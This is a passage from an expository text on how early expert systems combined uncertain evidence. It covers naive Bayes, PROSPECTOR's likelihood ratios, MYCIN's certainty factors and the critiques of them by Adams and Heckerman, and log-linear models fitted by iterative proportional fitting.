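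That record and the decline are compatible. A short list of carefully chosen symptoms leaves few chances to count evidence twice, but a longer list is likely to contain more overlapping findings, and the errors from double counting multiply.

As a remedy, Charniak proposed including the intermediate conditions that physicians use to explain why symptoms occur together. For example, patients with arteriosclerosis sometimes have lung symptoms, and a patient with one such symptom is more likely to have a second because of an intermediate condition, left heart syndrome, in which blood backs up into the lungs. If the program includes that condition as a variable, the lung symptoms may be independent given it.

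Suppose 40% of patients with arteriosclerosis have the syndrome, and that each of two lung symptoms occurs in 80% of those with it and 10% of those without. Each symptom then occurs in .4 × .8 + .6 × .1 = 38% of the patients. Both occur in .4 × .64 + .6 × .01 = 26%, nearly twice the 14% expected if the symptoms were independent given arteriosclerosis. The model represents this dependence without a separate probability for the pair. A third lung symptom would need only two more probabilities, one for patients with the syndrome and one for those without.

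The remedy doesn't always work. Charniak mentions two heart murmurs that are dependent given heart disease but have no natural intermediate condition to explain the connection. One suggestion for such cases was to give the combination its own rule, as MYCIN could. Charniak also thought that the objection to independence would rule out every scheme, Bayesian or otherwise. If the effect of each new symptom depended on the exact set of symptoms already seen, nobody would have the numbers that any scheme would need. That is a fair reply to anyone who proposes another simple way of combining evidence, but it does not make naive Bayes accurate.

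### PROSPECTOR's two ratios per rule

Duda, Hart and Nilsson (1976), in *Subjective Bayesian Methods For Rule-Based Inference Systems*, adapted Bayes' theorem to the if-then rules of an expert system, and PROSPECTOR used their method. Each rule from a finding to a conclusion carries two likelihood ratios. The program multiplies the odds of the conclusion by one of them if the finding is present and by the other if it is absent. PROSPECTOR's designers called these numbers LS and LN, for sufficiency and necessity:

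LS = P(e | c) / P(e | not c) and LN = P(not e | c) / P(not e | not c).

In the running table, e1 has an LS of .8 and an LN of 1.33, and e2 has an LS of .4 and an LN of 2.

Each finding needs two ratios, because how strongly its presence supports a hypothesis does little to determine how strongly its absence counts against it. Take a mineral that occurs at 1% of sites with a deposit and .1% of sites without one. Its LS is 10, but its LN is .99, so its absence is almost no evidence against a deposit. Another mineral might occur at 90% of sites with a deposit and 9% of those without. Its LS is also 10, but its LN is .11, so its absence is strong evidence against a deposit.

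A geologist is often unsure whether a finding is present, and in a network of rules the finding may be the uncertain conclusion of another rule. The natural solution is to average the probabilities of c with and without the finding, weighting each by how likely that case is. In the running table, P(c | e2) = .375 and P(c | not e2) = .75. If the probability of e2 is now .80, and the evidence for e2 bears on c only through e2, then the probability of c is .80 × .375 + .20 × .75 = .45.

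This works only if the expert's numbers are consistent. The prior probability of c and the two ratios for e2 imply that P(e2) is .40. Suppose the expert, asked separately, puts it at .60. A user who knows nothing about e2 would leave it at .60, and the average would be .60 × .375 + .40 × .75 = .525, so the probability of c would fall from .60 to .525 even though no one has observed anything.

Duda and colleagues expected such inconsistencies in any collection of subjective estimates and modified the method to cope with them. The program uses two straight lines that meet at the expert's priors, instead of one line between .75 and .375. With the prior of e2 at .60, c stays at .60 until evidence about e2 comes in. If the probability of e2 then rises to .80, halfway from .60 to 1, c falls halfway from .60 to .375, which is .4875. To combine several uncertain findings, the program converts each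 result into a ratio of new odds to prior odds (here .951 / 1.5 = .634) and multiplies the ratios.

The modification prevents a belief from changing without evidence, but it doesn't make the expert's numbers consistent. Henrion and colleagues note that PROSPECTOR's updating rules do not quite fit any coherent probabilistic interpretation.

### More than two hypotheses

With a single yes/no conclusion c, the method assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent given c and also given "not c", which is a strong assumption but a possible one. With three or more mutually exclusive hypotheses, a program that gives each hypothesis its own pair of ratios assumes independence given each hypothesis and given its negation. In 1981 Pednault, Zucker and Muresan claimed to have proved that if these assumptions hold for more than two exhaustive and mutually exclusive hypotheses, no evidence can change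 the probability of any of them.

Charniak accepted the result in 1983. *Independence Assumptions and Bayesian Updating* (Glymour, 1985) showed that it was false and traced the mistake to an algebraic error in a theorem by Hussain on which the proof relied. Glymour's counterexample has three equally likely hypotheses, H1, H2 and H3, and two pieces of evidence, E1 and E2. E1 behaves like a fair coin toss, independent of the hypotheses and of E2. E2 always occurs under H1 and never under the other two. All the independence assumptions therefore hold, yet seeing E2 raises the probability of H1 from 1/3 to 1.

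This case is rather special because E2 eliminates two hypotheses. Glymour left open whether the claim would be true if no hypothesis's probability could fall to zero, and Johnson answered that it would not. If E2 has probability 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 under the three hypotheses and E1 remains a coin toss, the assumptions still hold, and seeing E2 changes the hypotheses' probabilities from 1/3 each to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

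In both examples only E2 has any effect. With four equally likely hypotheses, Johnson constructed a case in which both pieces of evidence are informative:

| | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of E1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability of E2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Seeing E1 lowers the probability of H1 from 1/4 to 1/6 and raises that of H2 to 1/3, but leaves H3 and H4 at 1/4. Seeing E2 has the same effect on H3 and H4 and leaves H1 and H2 unchanged, so each hypothesis is affected by only one of the two pieces of evidence.

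Johnson proved that this is always so. Under the assumptions that Pednault and colleagues used, at most one piece of evidence can change the probability of any given hypothesis. The proof takes only a few lines. Let p, q and r be the probabilities of E1, of E2 and of both together. For one hypothesis H, let h be its prior probability, and let a and b be the probabilities of E1 and E2 given H. Independence given H means that H, E1 and E2 all occur with probability hab. Independence given "not H" then requires

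(r − hab)(1 − h) = (p − ha)(q − hb),

which simplifies to

r(1 − h) − hab = pq − h(pb + qa).

There is one such equation for each of the n hypotheses. When we add them up, the terms hab sum to r, the terms ha to p and the terms hb to q, which leaves

(n − 2)r = (n − 2)pq.

If n is greater than 2, it follows that r = pq, so E1 and E2 are independent in the whole population too. Putting pq in place of r in the equation for H gives

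(p − a)(q − b) = 0.

So either a = p, and E1 has no bearing on H, or b = q, and E2 has no bearing on it. With only two hypotheses, the sum reduces to 0 = 0, so the restriction does not affect a single yes/no conclusion.

Pednault and colleagues were therefore wrong to claim that no updating could occur. They were right that the assumptions were far too strong, because a diagnostic program is little use if only one finding can change the probability of each disease.

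In practice, the numbers an expert supplies will break the assumptions, and the program will give inconsistent answers. In the thermometer example, a fever reading has a likelihood ratio of .9 / .3 = 3 for a high temperature, .5 / .5 = 1 for a middling one and .1 / .7 = .143 for a low one. If both thermometers show a fever and the program applies each ratio twice, starting from odds of 1 to 2, it gives probabilities of .818, .333 and .010, which add up to 1.16 instead of 1.

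The mistake is using a fixed ratio for the second reading. After the first reading, a temperature that is not high is more likely to be middling than low, so the second reading favours "high" by a factor of only .9 / .433 = 2.08.

Johnson recommended keeping the assumption of independence given each hypothesis and dropping it given the hypothesis's negation. Glymour reports that Pearl and Kim had already argued for this on empirical grounds and shown that it allowed efficient updating. The program multiplies the probabilities of the findings within each hypothesis, weights each product by the hypothesis's prior, and divides by the total. For the thermometers, the products .81, .25 and .01 give .757, .234 and .009, which are exact and add up to 1. Warner's heart program had used the same procedure for its 33 categories in 1961.

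## MYCIN's certainty factors

The procedure Johnson recommended requires a prior probability for every disease and the probability of every finding given each disease. Shortliffe and Buchanan did not expect to get such numbers for MYCIN, which had 120 organisms on its list of possible causes of infection. Their medical experts could supply if-then rules and roughly indicate how strongly the evidence in each rule supported its conclusion. In their 1975 paper, Shortliffe and Buchanan tried to approximate the belief in a diagnosis given all the evidence using only these numbers, one for each rule.

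One of MYCIN's rules identifies streptococcus. If the organism is gram-positive (it holds a violet laboratory stain), is round and grows in chains, there is suggestive evidence, of strength .7, that it is a streptococcus. If the .7 were a conditional probability, the probability that the organism is something else would be .3. The expert behind the rule accepted the .7 but rejected the .3, because the three observations were not evidence against streptococcus.

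The puzzle disappears if the number measures a change in belief. Suppose the laboratory results raised the probability of streptococcus from .05 to .70. The results are then entirely in its favour, since the probability that the organism is not streptococcus fell from .95 to .30.

### Belief and disbelief

Shortliffe and Buchanan defined two measures, using the probability of a hypothesis h before and after evidence e. The measure of belief, MB, applies when the evidence raises the probability:

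MB = (P(h | e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h)).

The measure of disbelief, MD, applies when the evidence lowers it:

MD = (P(h) − P(h | e)) / P(h).

Each is zero when the other applies. MB is the fraction of the doubt about h that the evidence removes, and MD is the fraction of the belief that it removes. The certainty factor is the difference,

CF = MB − MD,

which runs from −1, when the evidence disproves h, to 1, when it proves h.

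If evidence raises the probability of streptococcus from .05 to .70, the certainty factor is .65 / .95 = .68, which is close to the final probability. The two are close whenever the prior is small. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, defended MYCIN's neglect of priors because each of the many competing organisms has a small prior. But MYCIN also used certainty factors for yes/no questions, where one of the two answers always has a prior of at least .5. A rise from .60 to .70 gives a certainty factor of only .25.

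The definitions explained what a certainty factor meant, but hardly anyone used them to calculate one for a rule. Experts supplied most of the factors directly, and a few came from published statistics, such as those relating the cause of meningitis to the patient's age.

### How MYCIN combined its rules

When two rules support the same hypothesis, MYCIN combines them by the formula

MB = MB1 + MB2 × (1 − MB1).

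The second rule removes a fraction MB2 of the doubt left by the first. If another rule supports streptococcus with strength .4, the total is .7 + .4 × .3 = .82. The order of the rules makes no difference, and the total can't exceed 1. The 1975 version of the program combined disbelief by the same formula, kept separate totals for belief and disbelief, and subtracted total disbelief from total belief at the end.

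The conditions in a rule may also be uncertain. If a rule joins several conditions by "and", MYCIN multiplies the rule's own certainty factor by the smallest of the conditions' factors. Suppose the organism is definitely gram-positive and round, but the certainty factor for chains is .6. The rule then contributes .7 × .6 = .42. If a condition's certainty factor is .2 or less, the rule has no effect. This threshold has no basis in the theory, but it keeps the program from asking the physician many questions that could hardly affect the result.

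Together, the subtraction and the threshold caused a problem. Suppose eight or nine rules support a hypothesis, with certainty factors between .4 and .8, and bring the total belief to about .999. If one contrary rule has a strength of .8, the result is .999 − .8 = .199, which is below the threshold. A single rule has cancelled all the others. According to Buchanan and Shortliffe, this occasionally led MYCIN to wrong conclusions, and in about 1977 their colleague Bill van Melle changed the formula for conflicting evidence to

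CF = (MB − MD) / (1 − min(MB, MD)).

The same rules now give .199 / .2, or more than .99. Closely balanced evidence still gives a weak result. With belief of .55 and disbelief of .50, for example, the certainty factor is .05 / .50 = .10. The change also let the program store one running total for each hypothesis instead of two. Rules that all support a hypothesis, or all oppose it, combine as before.

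### Findings that interact

An expert who knew that certain findings interacted could put them in the premise of one rule and give the combination its own certainty factor. The streptococcus rule combines three observations this way and assigns no weight to a round shape or to chains alone. Shortliffe insisted in his thesis that dependent pieces of evidence go into a single rule. This avoids the independence assumption wherever the expert has noticed a dependence, but it requires another rule for each combination that matters.

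The method was less convenient for alternatives. MYCIN did not allow "or" as the main connective of a premise, so an expert who thought that any of A, B or C supported D would write three rules. If each rule has a strength of .5 and all three conditions hold, the total is 1 − .5³ = .875. The expert might well have given .5 to a single rule covering all three. Buchanan and Shortliffe knew about the discrepancy but never saw a clear need to fix it, so they left it.

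Many weak rules can also add up to near certainty. Ten rules with a strength of .3 give 1 − .7¹⁰ = .97. That is reasonable if each rule rests on separate evidence, but not if the evidence overlaps.

### The running table

In the table from Vaughan and colleagues, both findings count against c, so each has a measure of disbelief:

- for e1, MD = (.60 − .545) / .60 = .091
- for e2, MD = (.60 − .375) / .60 = .375

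The combined disbelief is .091 + .375 × (1 − .091) = .432. This reduces the prior belief of .60 by 43.2%, giving P(c | e1 and e2) = .60 × .568 = .341. The exact probability is .25, which corresponds to a disbelief of .583.

A rule can also apply to an absent finding, and in this example the absence of either finding supports c. The next table shows the final certainty factor for each pattern, converted back into a probability.

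| Findings | Exact P(c) | MYCIN, 1975 formula | MYCIN, revised formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | .80 | .792 | .792 |
| e2 only | .50 | .475 | .45 |
| e1 only | .714 | .714 | .725 |
| Both | .25 | .341 | .341 |

The certainty factors given to MYCIN here are exact, so all the errors come from the combining rules. The largest error is again for the case with both findings, where e1 and e2 reinforce each other in a way that can't be seen from their separate certainty factors. A single rule for the pair, with a certainty factor of −.583, would correct it. The 1977 revision slightly increases the error for both mixed patterns, but it was designed to handle lopsided evidence, a problem that doesn't arise with only two findings.

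### Adams's derivation

The answer of .341 is the same one that Bayes' theorem gave earlier, before any rescaling, on the assumption that the findings are independent both in the whole population and given c. In 1976 Adams showed that this agreement was not a coincidence.

Bayes' theorem can be written as P(h | e) / P(h) = P(e | h) / P(e). For evidence against h, the left-hand side equals 1 − MD, so

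1 − MD = P(e | h) / P(e).

Now take two findings that both count against h. If they are independent in the whole population and also given h, the top and bottom of this fraction both split into products, and

1 − MD = (1 − MD1) × (1 − MD2).

Multiplying this out gives MYCIN's combining rule. In the running table it gives .909 × .625 = .568, as before. Evidence for h is evidence against "not h", so the rule for belief follows in the same way if the findings are independent both in the whole population and among cases where h is false.

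Shortliffe and Buchanan had offered their model as an alternative to probability theory, but Adams concluded that they had largely reinvented a special case of it. Two parts of the model did not fit the theory. Once a piece of evidence had proved a hypothesis, MYCIN ignored all evidence against that hypothesis. It also calculated the certainty factor by subtracting disbelief from belief, which has no counterpart in probability theory.

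The derivation also exposed restrictions that the 1975 paper had not mentioned. One is the limit on second findings described in the previous section: if one finding raises a disease from 1/11 to 8/11, no other can raise it from 1/11 to more than 1/8 on its own. In MYCIN's terms, the first finding has an MB of .7, and the MB of the second is at most

(1/8 − 1/11) / (10/11) = .0375.

(Adams's text has .035.) An expert who writes the second rule without thinking of the first could easily choose .5.

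Using the rule for both belief and disbelief is more restrictive still. If the presence of a finding supports h, its absence counts against h. To justify the rule when two such findings are both present and also when both are absent, one needs independence overall, given h and given "not h". But if the findings are independent given h and given "not h", then P(e1 and e2) exceeds P(e1) × P(e2) by

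P(h) × P(not h) × [P(e1 | h) − P(e1 | not h)] × [P(e2 | h) − P(e2 | not h)].

If the findings are independent overall, this is zero. If h is still in doubt, one of the two brackets must then be zero, so one of the findings is equally common with and without h and is not evidence about h.

Adams also objected to ranking hypotheses by their certainty factors. Suppose the evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from .8 to .9 and of another from .2 to .8. The first has a certainty factor of .1 / .2 = .5 and the second .6 / .8 = .75, so MYCIN would rank the less probable hypothesis higher. The certainty factor measures how much the evidence has changed belief in each hypothesis, whereas a physician choosing a treatment needs to know how probable each hypothesis now is. Ranking by certainty factor gives the same order as ranking by probability if all the priors are equal.

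MYCIN's formula for two hypotheses being true together also needed unstated assumptions. It takes the smaller of their two measures of belief. If the evidence supported streptococcus with .5 and staphylococcus with .4, the belief that a single organism was both would be .4, even though no organism can be both. Adams doubted that MYCIN relied on this formula much.

### Why MYCIN worked anyway

Adams accepted that MYCIN performed well despite these problems, and thought this was probably because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple. Adams warned that the same model could not do as well in many other fields.

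Buchanan and Shortliffe largely agreed. They added that MYCIN selected a group of leading organisms and then looked for drugs to cover them, so it did not have to name the single best diagnosis, and the exact order within the group mattered little. Shortliffe had noticed several of the same limitations, and in January 1976 he wrote an internal memo comparing five alternative models, one of which added prior probabilities. The group never implemented that one because time was short, the program was already making good decisions, and some members preferred to ask experts for one number per rule rather than two or more.

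In 1979 Clancey, a student on the project, and Cooper tested how much the exact numbers mattered. They reran ten meningitis cases from an earlier evaluation with every rule's certainty factor rounded to a coarser scale. With five intervals, for example, the only positive values left were .2, .4, .6, .8 and 1. They then compared MYCIN's choices of organisms and treatment with its original ones.

| Intervals between 0 and 1 | Different organisms | Of these, different treatment too | Same organisms and treatment |
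| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 1 |

Even on the coarsest scale, which changed the list of organisms in nine of the ten cases, the treatment stayed the same in seven. Buchanan and Shortliffe attributed this to the medical field, where one drug often works against many organisms. They also noted that a conclusion often depended on a single rule, so the program seldom needed the combining formula except for a few key questions.

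Rounding to ten or five intervals was a mild test because it did not change .8 and .2, the most common values in MYCIN apart from those of rules that were certain. Rounding to two intervals changed .8 to 1 and .2 to 0, so many strong rules became certain and many weak ones disappeared. This probably explains much of the sharp change in the last row.

Victor Yu, who wrote the meningitis rules, gave some of them strengths as low as .05, .10 and .15 so that several together could pass the .2 threshold. Clancey objected in 1976 that nobody had a sure sense of the difference between .05 and .10, and Yu replied that the meningitis rules were certainly sensitive to their numbers. Rounding to five intervals removes most distinctions of that size, yet it changed no treatment in the ten cases.

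The experiment showed that MYCIN tolerated imprecise numbers, but it could not show that the combining rule was right. Every run used the same rule, and Clancey and Cooper compared the results with MYCIN's earlier output rather than with the patients' true infections.

Many certainty factors also measured more than belief. One rule suggests treating burned patients for *Pseudomonas*, a bacterium that resists most common antibiotics and is often fatal. The rule omits several other organisms that can infect burns, and experts gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight because missing it was so dangerous. In *Major Lessons from This Work* (1984), Buchanan and Shortliffe concluded that a certainty factor was better understood as the importance of acting on a conclusion. This partly answers Adams's complaint about ranking, since the most probable organism is not always the most urgent to treat. However,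 the user cannot tell whether a high number means that an infection is likely or that it is dangerous.

### A reading in terms of likelihood ratios

Heckerman (1986), in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, found a further fault in the original definition. The final probability depends on the order in which the rules are applied. Suppose h has a probability of .40, and one rule supports it with .7 while another opposes it with −.5. Applying the supporting rule first raises the probability to .82, and the opposing rule then lowers it to .41. In the reverse order, the probability falls to .20 and then rises to .76. The results differ because the definition measures support as a fraction of the distance to 1 and opposition as a fraction of the distance to 0, and each rule changes both distances for the next.

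Heckerman therefore set the definition aside and kept the properties that its inventors had wanted, such as a result that does not depend on order. Every probabilistic quantity with these properties turned out to be a transformation of the likelihood ratio, P(e | h) / P(e | not h). A later overview, Heckerman's *The Certainty-Factor Model*, gives the version that fits MYCIN. Writing λ for the ratio,

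CF = 1 − 1/λ if λ is at least 1, and CF = λ − 1 if it is less.

With certainty factors defined this way, MYCIN's revised rule is exactly equivalent to multiplying likelihood ratios. In the running table, e1 has a ratio of .8 and e2 a ratio of .4, so their certainty factors are −.2 and −.6. MYCIN combines them into −(.2 + .6 × .8) = −.68, which corresponds to a ratio of .32 and a probability of .324, the same as naive Bayes gives.

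The revised formula also works for conflicting evidence. If e1 is present and e2 is absent, the ratios are .8 and 2, and the certainty factors are −.2 and .5. The formula gives .3 / .8 = .375, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.6, the product of .8 and 2. The 1975 subtraction would give .3, or a ratio of 1.43. Van Melle revised the formula for practical reasons, and in doing so turned the combining rule into Bayes' theorem with conditional independence.

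The experts' numbers may not have fitted this reading. Interviewers asked vaguely how strongly the evidence confirmed the hypothesis. According to Horvitz and Heckerman, in *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence*, the experts' answers were closer to the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence than to a change in belief. The distinction matters most for rare conditions. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 99 raises the probability of a disease from .01 to only .50, but raises that of a disease already at .50 to .99. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, but an expert who reported the final probability would give very different numbers.

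Heckerman's remedy was to ask experts to suppose that the hypothesis had a probability of one half, and then to say how probable it would be given the evidence. An answer of .80 implies a likelihood ratio of 4, and therefore a certainty factor of .75.

This interpretation makes the independence assumptions explicit. Findings must be independent given the hypothesis and given its negation. For a yes/no conclusion, these are the assumptions of naive Bayes, but MYCIN had to choose among many organisms. Johnson proved that under these assumptions, when there are more than two mutually exclusive hypotheses, at most one piece of evidence can change the probability of each. The model therefore needed stronger assumptions than those of naive Bayes, which Shortliffe and Buchanan had designed it to avoid.

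No such reading justifies MYCIN's rule for chains. In Heckerman's example, liking parties suggests that someone is an extrovert (.8), liking solo backpacking suggests the opposite (−.5), and being an extrovert suggests doing social work (.4). For someone who likes both, MYCIN calculates (.8 − .5) / (1 − .5) = .6 for being an extrovert and .6 × .4 = .24 for doing social work. For someone who likes only backpacking, the belief in social work should fall if introverts do less of it, but MYCIN leaves that belief unchanged because a rule has no effect when its premise becomes less likely. PROSPECTOR avoided this particular problem by giving each rule a second number to use when its evidence is absent.

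### Are rules modular?

Part of the appeal of certainty factors was that an expert could add or change one rule without touching the others. Heckerman and Horvitz (1986), in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, argued that this property, modularity, had two meanings. After someone adds or deletes a rule, it can mean that the program still runs or that the remaining rules are still correct. Logical rules are modular in both senses. For example, if two lines are parallel, they do not meet, whatever else we learn about them. Uncertain rules are usually modular only in the first sense.

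A rule may have no single correct certainty factor, because the right value can depend on earlier evidence. In one example, the first of two urns contains one white ball and two black ones, and the second contains two white and one black. Someone picks an urn at random and draws balls without putting them back. The rule is "if black, then the first urn." A black ball on the first draw is twice as likely from the first urn, so the rule's certainty factor is .5. A second black ball proves that it is the first urn, since the other has only one, so the factor is then 1. If the first ball was white, a black one on the second draw again has a factor of .5.

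Clancey had run into the problem ten years earlier and described it to the MYCIN group in a memo about umbrellas. He wrote three rules that each seemed sensible to him. A forecast of a 20% chance of rain supports rain with a certainty factor of .1, many clouds support it with .1, and summer opposes it with −.9. If all three conditions hold, the 1975 formula gives .19 − .9 = −.71. But Clancey's own figure for the combination was .5, because he expected neither clouds nor a forecast of rain in summer and so took them far more seriously then. The revised formula would give −.88, which is even further from his figure.

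MYCIN's builders ignored some of these dependences for a practical reason. They could not know in advance which test results would be available, so they wrote overlapping rules. For example, a high fever and a high white cell count both indicate a severe infection, and the program could use one if the other was missing. When it had both, it counted both in full. Buchanan and Shortliffe acknowledged that this conflicted with the model's independence assumptions. They relied on experts to notice the overlaps and adjust the certainty factors by hand, which means the right certainty factor for a rule depended on the other rules.

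Heckerman's overview illustrates the danger with news reports of thousands of deaths after the Chernobyl disaster. Suppose radio, television and newspaper reports each have a certainty factor of .6. MYCIN's rule combines them into 1 − .4³ = .936. If all three repeat the same telephone interview, the combined figure should stay near .6, but the rule still gives .936.

The failure is more serious when one effect has two possible causes, as with the person who sneezes because of a cold or an allergy. In another of Heckerman's examples, two neighbours phone Mr Holmes to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. One is a practical joker. Under the rules, their calls have strengths of .5 and .9 as evidence for the alarm, and these combine to .95. The alarm supports burglary with a strength of .99, so the certainty factor for burglary is .99 × .95 = .94.

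Holmes then hears a radio report of an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm. The report supports an earthquake with a certainty factor of .9998, and an earthquake supports the alarm with a factor of .95. The certainty factor for the alarm rises to .9975, and the one for burglary rises to .988. The factor for burglary should have fallen, because the earthquake explains the alarm. It rises because the rule from alarm to burglary applies in the same way regardless of which evidence supports the alarm.

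Adding a rule that an earthquake counts against burglary, with a strength of −.7, would lower the belief in burglary even when nobody has telephoned, although news of an earthquake should then have almost no effect. In *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* (1987), Heckerman and Horvitz show that separate rules for each combination of observations can get the answers right. For example, a telephone call supports burglary with .8 if there is no report of an earthquake, and with .1 if there is one.

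With two observations, this takes four rules for burglary. If Holmes had to infer the earthquake from many small clues in a garbled broadcast, the number of rules would grow exponentially with the number of clues, as the size of the joint table does.

Rules also have to run from evidence to hypothesis, the direction experts find harder to judge. Heckerman notes that physicians prefer to estimate how often a disease causes a symptom, which is also the more stable figure.

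Buchanan and Shortliffe conceded in 1984 that their theoretical justification of certainty factors had been "flawed", and recommended treating the model as a set of practical rules. They also said that experts in MYCIN's field needed no more than four or five degrees of strength. The original case against Bayes' theorem had weakened too. Wyatt (1999), in *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning*, points out that de Dombal's program used simple Bayesian methods with 55 findings and halved the rates of serious errors and unnecessary surgery in 12 hospitals, while MYCIN never entered routine clinical use. By then, Heckerman and Shortliffe had critically reviewed the certainty-factor model in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* and recommended replacing it with belief networks, another name for Bayesian networks.

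## Log-linear models: keeping some interactions and dropping the rest

Naive Bayes and certainty factors fix in advance how findings combine. Statisticians who analysed surveys and hospital records instead modelled the joint table and used the data to help decide which of its dependences to leave out. The standard account was *Discrete Multivariate Analysis*, a 1975 textbook by Bishop, Fienberg and Holland, which Vaughan and colleagues cite as a basis for their inference engine.

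*Three Centuries of Categorical Data Analysis* (Fienberg and Rinaldo, 2006) traces the approach to a dispute that began around 1900. Karl Pearson assumed that a continuous, normally distributed quantity underlay every yes/no variable, even "dead or alive". George Udny Yule treated the categories as inherently discrete and measured association with odds ratios. Yule's view led to the log-linear model. In 1963 Birch wrote the logarithm of each cell's expected count as a sum of terms, and a few years later Bishop applied the idea to the National Halothane Study, an investigation of deaths after surgery. The study's tables were too big for the largest computers of the time, and many of their cells were empty.

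### Interactions and odds ratios

The odds ratio of e1 and e2 is the odds of e2 when e1 is present, divided by the odds of e2 when e1 is absent. In the running table this is (.20 / .35) / (.20 / .25) = .714. A ratio of 1 would mean no association. The ratio would stay the same if a clinic began to see twice as many patients with e1 and nothing else about those patients changed.

Within each value of c, the odds ratio is different:

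- when c is false, (.05 × .15) / (.10 × .10) = .75
- when c is true, (.20 × .05) / (.10 × .25) = .40

A log-linear model builds the whole table out of such ratios. Let each variable equal 1 if true and 0 if false. The full model for three variables is

log P(e1, e2, c) = u + u₁e1 + u₂e2 + u₃c + u₁₂e1e2 + u₁₃e1c + u₂₃e2c + u₁₂₃e1e2c.

A term counts only when all its variables are true. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying, so the model is easier to read as a list of factors. The running table has these:

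| Term | Factor | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | .05 | the cell in which nothing is true |
| e1 | 2 | .10 / .05 |
| e2 | 2 | .10 / .05 |
| c | 4 | .20 / .05 |
| e1 and e2 | .75 | their odds ratio when c is false |
| e1 and c | .625 | their odds ratio when e2 is false |
| e2 and c | .25 | their odds ratio when e1 is false |
| e1, e2 and c | .533 | .40 / .75 |

For example, the cell in which e1 and c are true but e2 is false is .05 × 2 × 4 × .625 = .25. The cell in which all three are true is the product of all eight factors, which is .05.

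Terms that involve two or more variables are called interactions. The three-way interaction is the amount by which e2 changes the weight of e1 as evidence. Its factor of .533 lowers e1's multiplier for the odds of c from .625 to .333.

With all its terms, the model is the joint table in another form. It has seven free numbers, as before, because the cells must add up to 1, which fixes the constant. Setting some interactions to zero makes their factors 1 and leaves fewer free numbers. Statisticians usually work with hierarchical models. If such a model leaves out the interaction of two variables, it also leaves out every larger interaction that contains both.

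For twenty yes/no variables there are 20 single terms and 190 pairs. A model that keeps these terms and drops all larger interactions needs 210 numbers instead of 1,048,575. Adding every three-way interaction would raise the total to 1,350. The 210 numbers are also much easier to estimate, because the marginal table for two variables has only four cells. A hospital with 100,000 records has an average of 25,000 patients per cell in that table, compared with 0.095 per cell in the full table.

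### Two assumptions that are easy to confuse

Dropping the three-way interaction makes the odds ratio between e1 and e2 the same whether c is true or false. That common value can be anything, so e1 and e2 may still be dependent given c. Conditional independence given c requires both odds ratios to be 1, which removes the e1–e2 interaction as well. In the running table the two ratios differ and neither is 1, so both assumptions fail.

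Naive Bayes is a log-linear model. It keeps the terms for single variables and for the pairs that link each finding to the conclusion, and drops the rest. For nineteen findings that leaves 20 + 19 = 39 numbers, the same total as before. The all-pairs model adds a term for each of the 171 pairs of findings.

A log-linear model is often drawn as a graph, with a line between any two variables that share an interaction. In a hierarchical model with no zero probabilities, a missing line means that the two variables are independent once all the others are known. However, different models can have the same graph. *Revisiting Madigan and Mosurski* (2025) gives an example with four variables, in which one model has a three-way interaction and the other has only the three pairwise interactions among those variables. A model that keeps every interaction its graph allows is called graphical. The all-pairs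 model is not graphical, because its graph has a line between every two variables and is therefore the same as the graph of the unrestricted table, which also has the higher-order interactions.

### Fitting the model by repeated scaling

Birch showed that the best-fitting table (the one that makes the observed data most probable) exactly reproduces the observed marginals that correspond to the model's largest terms. So to fit the all-pairs model to the running table, we need a table with the same three pairwise marginals and no three-way interaction. We can find this table with iterative proportional fitting (IPF), which Deming and Stephan published in 1940 as a way to adjust a sample to match known population totals.

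The procedure starts with .125 in every cell and rescales the table to match one marginal at a time.

1. *Match e1 and e2.* The two cells in which both are true add up to .25, but the correct marginal is .20, so both are multiplied by .8. The other pairs of cells get their own factors.
2. *Match e1 and c.* The cells with neither e1 nor c now add up to .225 and should add up to .15, so their factor is .667.
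3. *Match e2 and c.* The cells with both now add up to .242 and should add up to .15, so their factor is .619.

| True variables | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | Final fit | Running table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | .125 | .083 | .052 | .043 | .05 |
| e2 | .100 | .067 | .106 | .107 | .10 |
| e1 | .175 | .159 | .098 | .107 | .10 |
| e1, e2 | .100 | .091 | .144 | .143 | .15 |
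| c | .125 | .167 | .210 | .207 | .20 |
| e2, c | .100 | .133 | .083 | .093 | .10 |
| e1, c | .175 | .191 | .240 | .243 | .25 |
| e1, e2, c | .100 | .109 | .068 | .057 | .05 |

Step 3 changes the marginal that step 1 had matched. The cells with both e1 and e2 now add up to .212 instead of .20, so the procedure repeats the steps. P(c | e1 and e2) is .319 after one round and .294 after two, and it converges to .287. The final table is also the one with the highest entropy among all tables with the same marginals.

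The starting table matters because the fitting steps preserve its three-way interaction. A uniform table has none, since every odds ratio in it is 1. Each step multiplies a cell by a factor that depends on only two variables, which can change the odds ratio of e1 and e2, but only by the same factor for both values of c. In the final fit, that odds ratio is .53 for both values. *Zero patterns in multi-way binary contingency tables with uniform margins* (2025) describes the same general recipe of starting from a table that satisfies the desired independences and then adjusting its marginals.

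The answers for the four patterns of findings are:

| Findings | Exact P(c) | Naive Bayes | All pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | .80 | .80 | .829 |
| e2 only | .50 | .444 | .463 |
| e1 only | .714 | .706 | .693 |
| Both | .25 | .324 | .287 |

The extra interaction halves the error when both findings are present and also reduces it when only e2 is present. It slightly increases the error for the other two patterns. The all-pairs model describes the table better as a whole, but that does not guarantee a better answer to every question.

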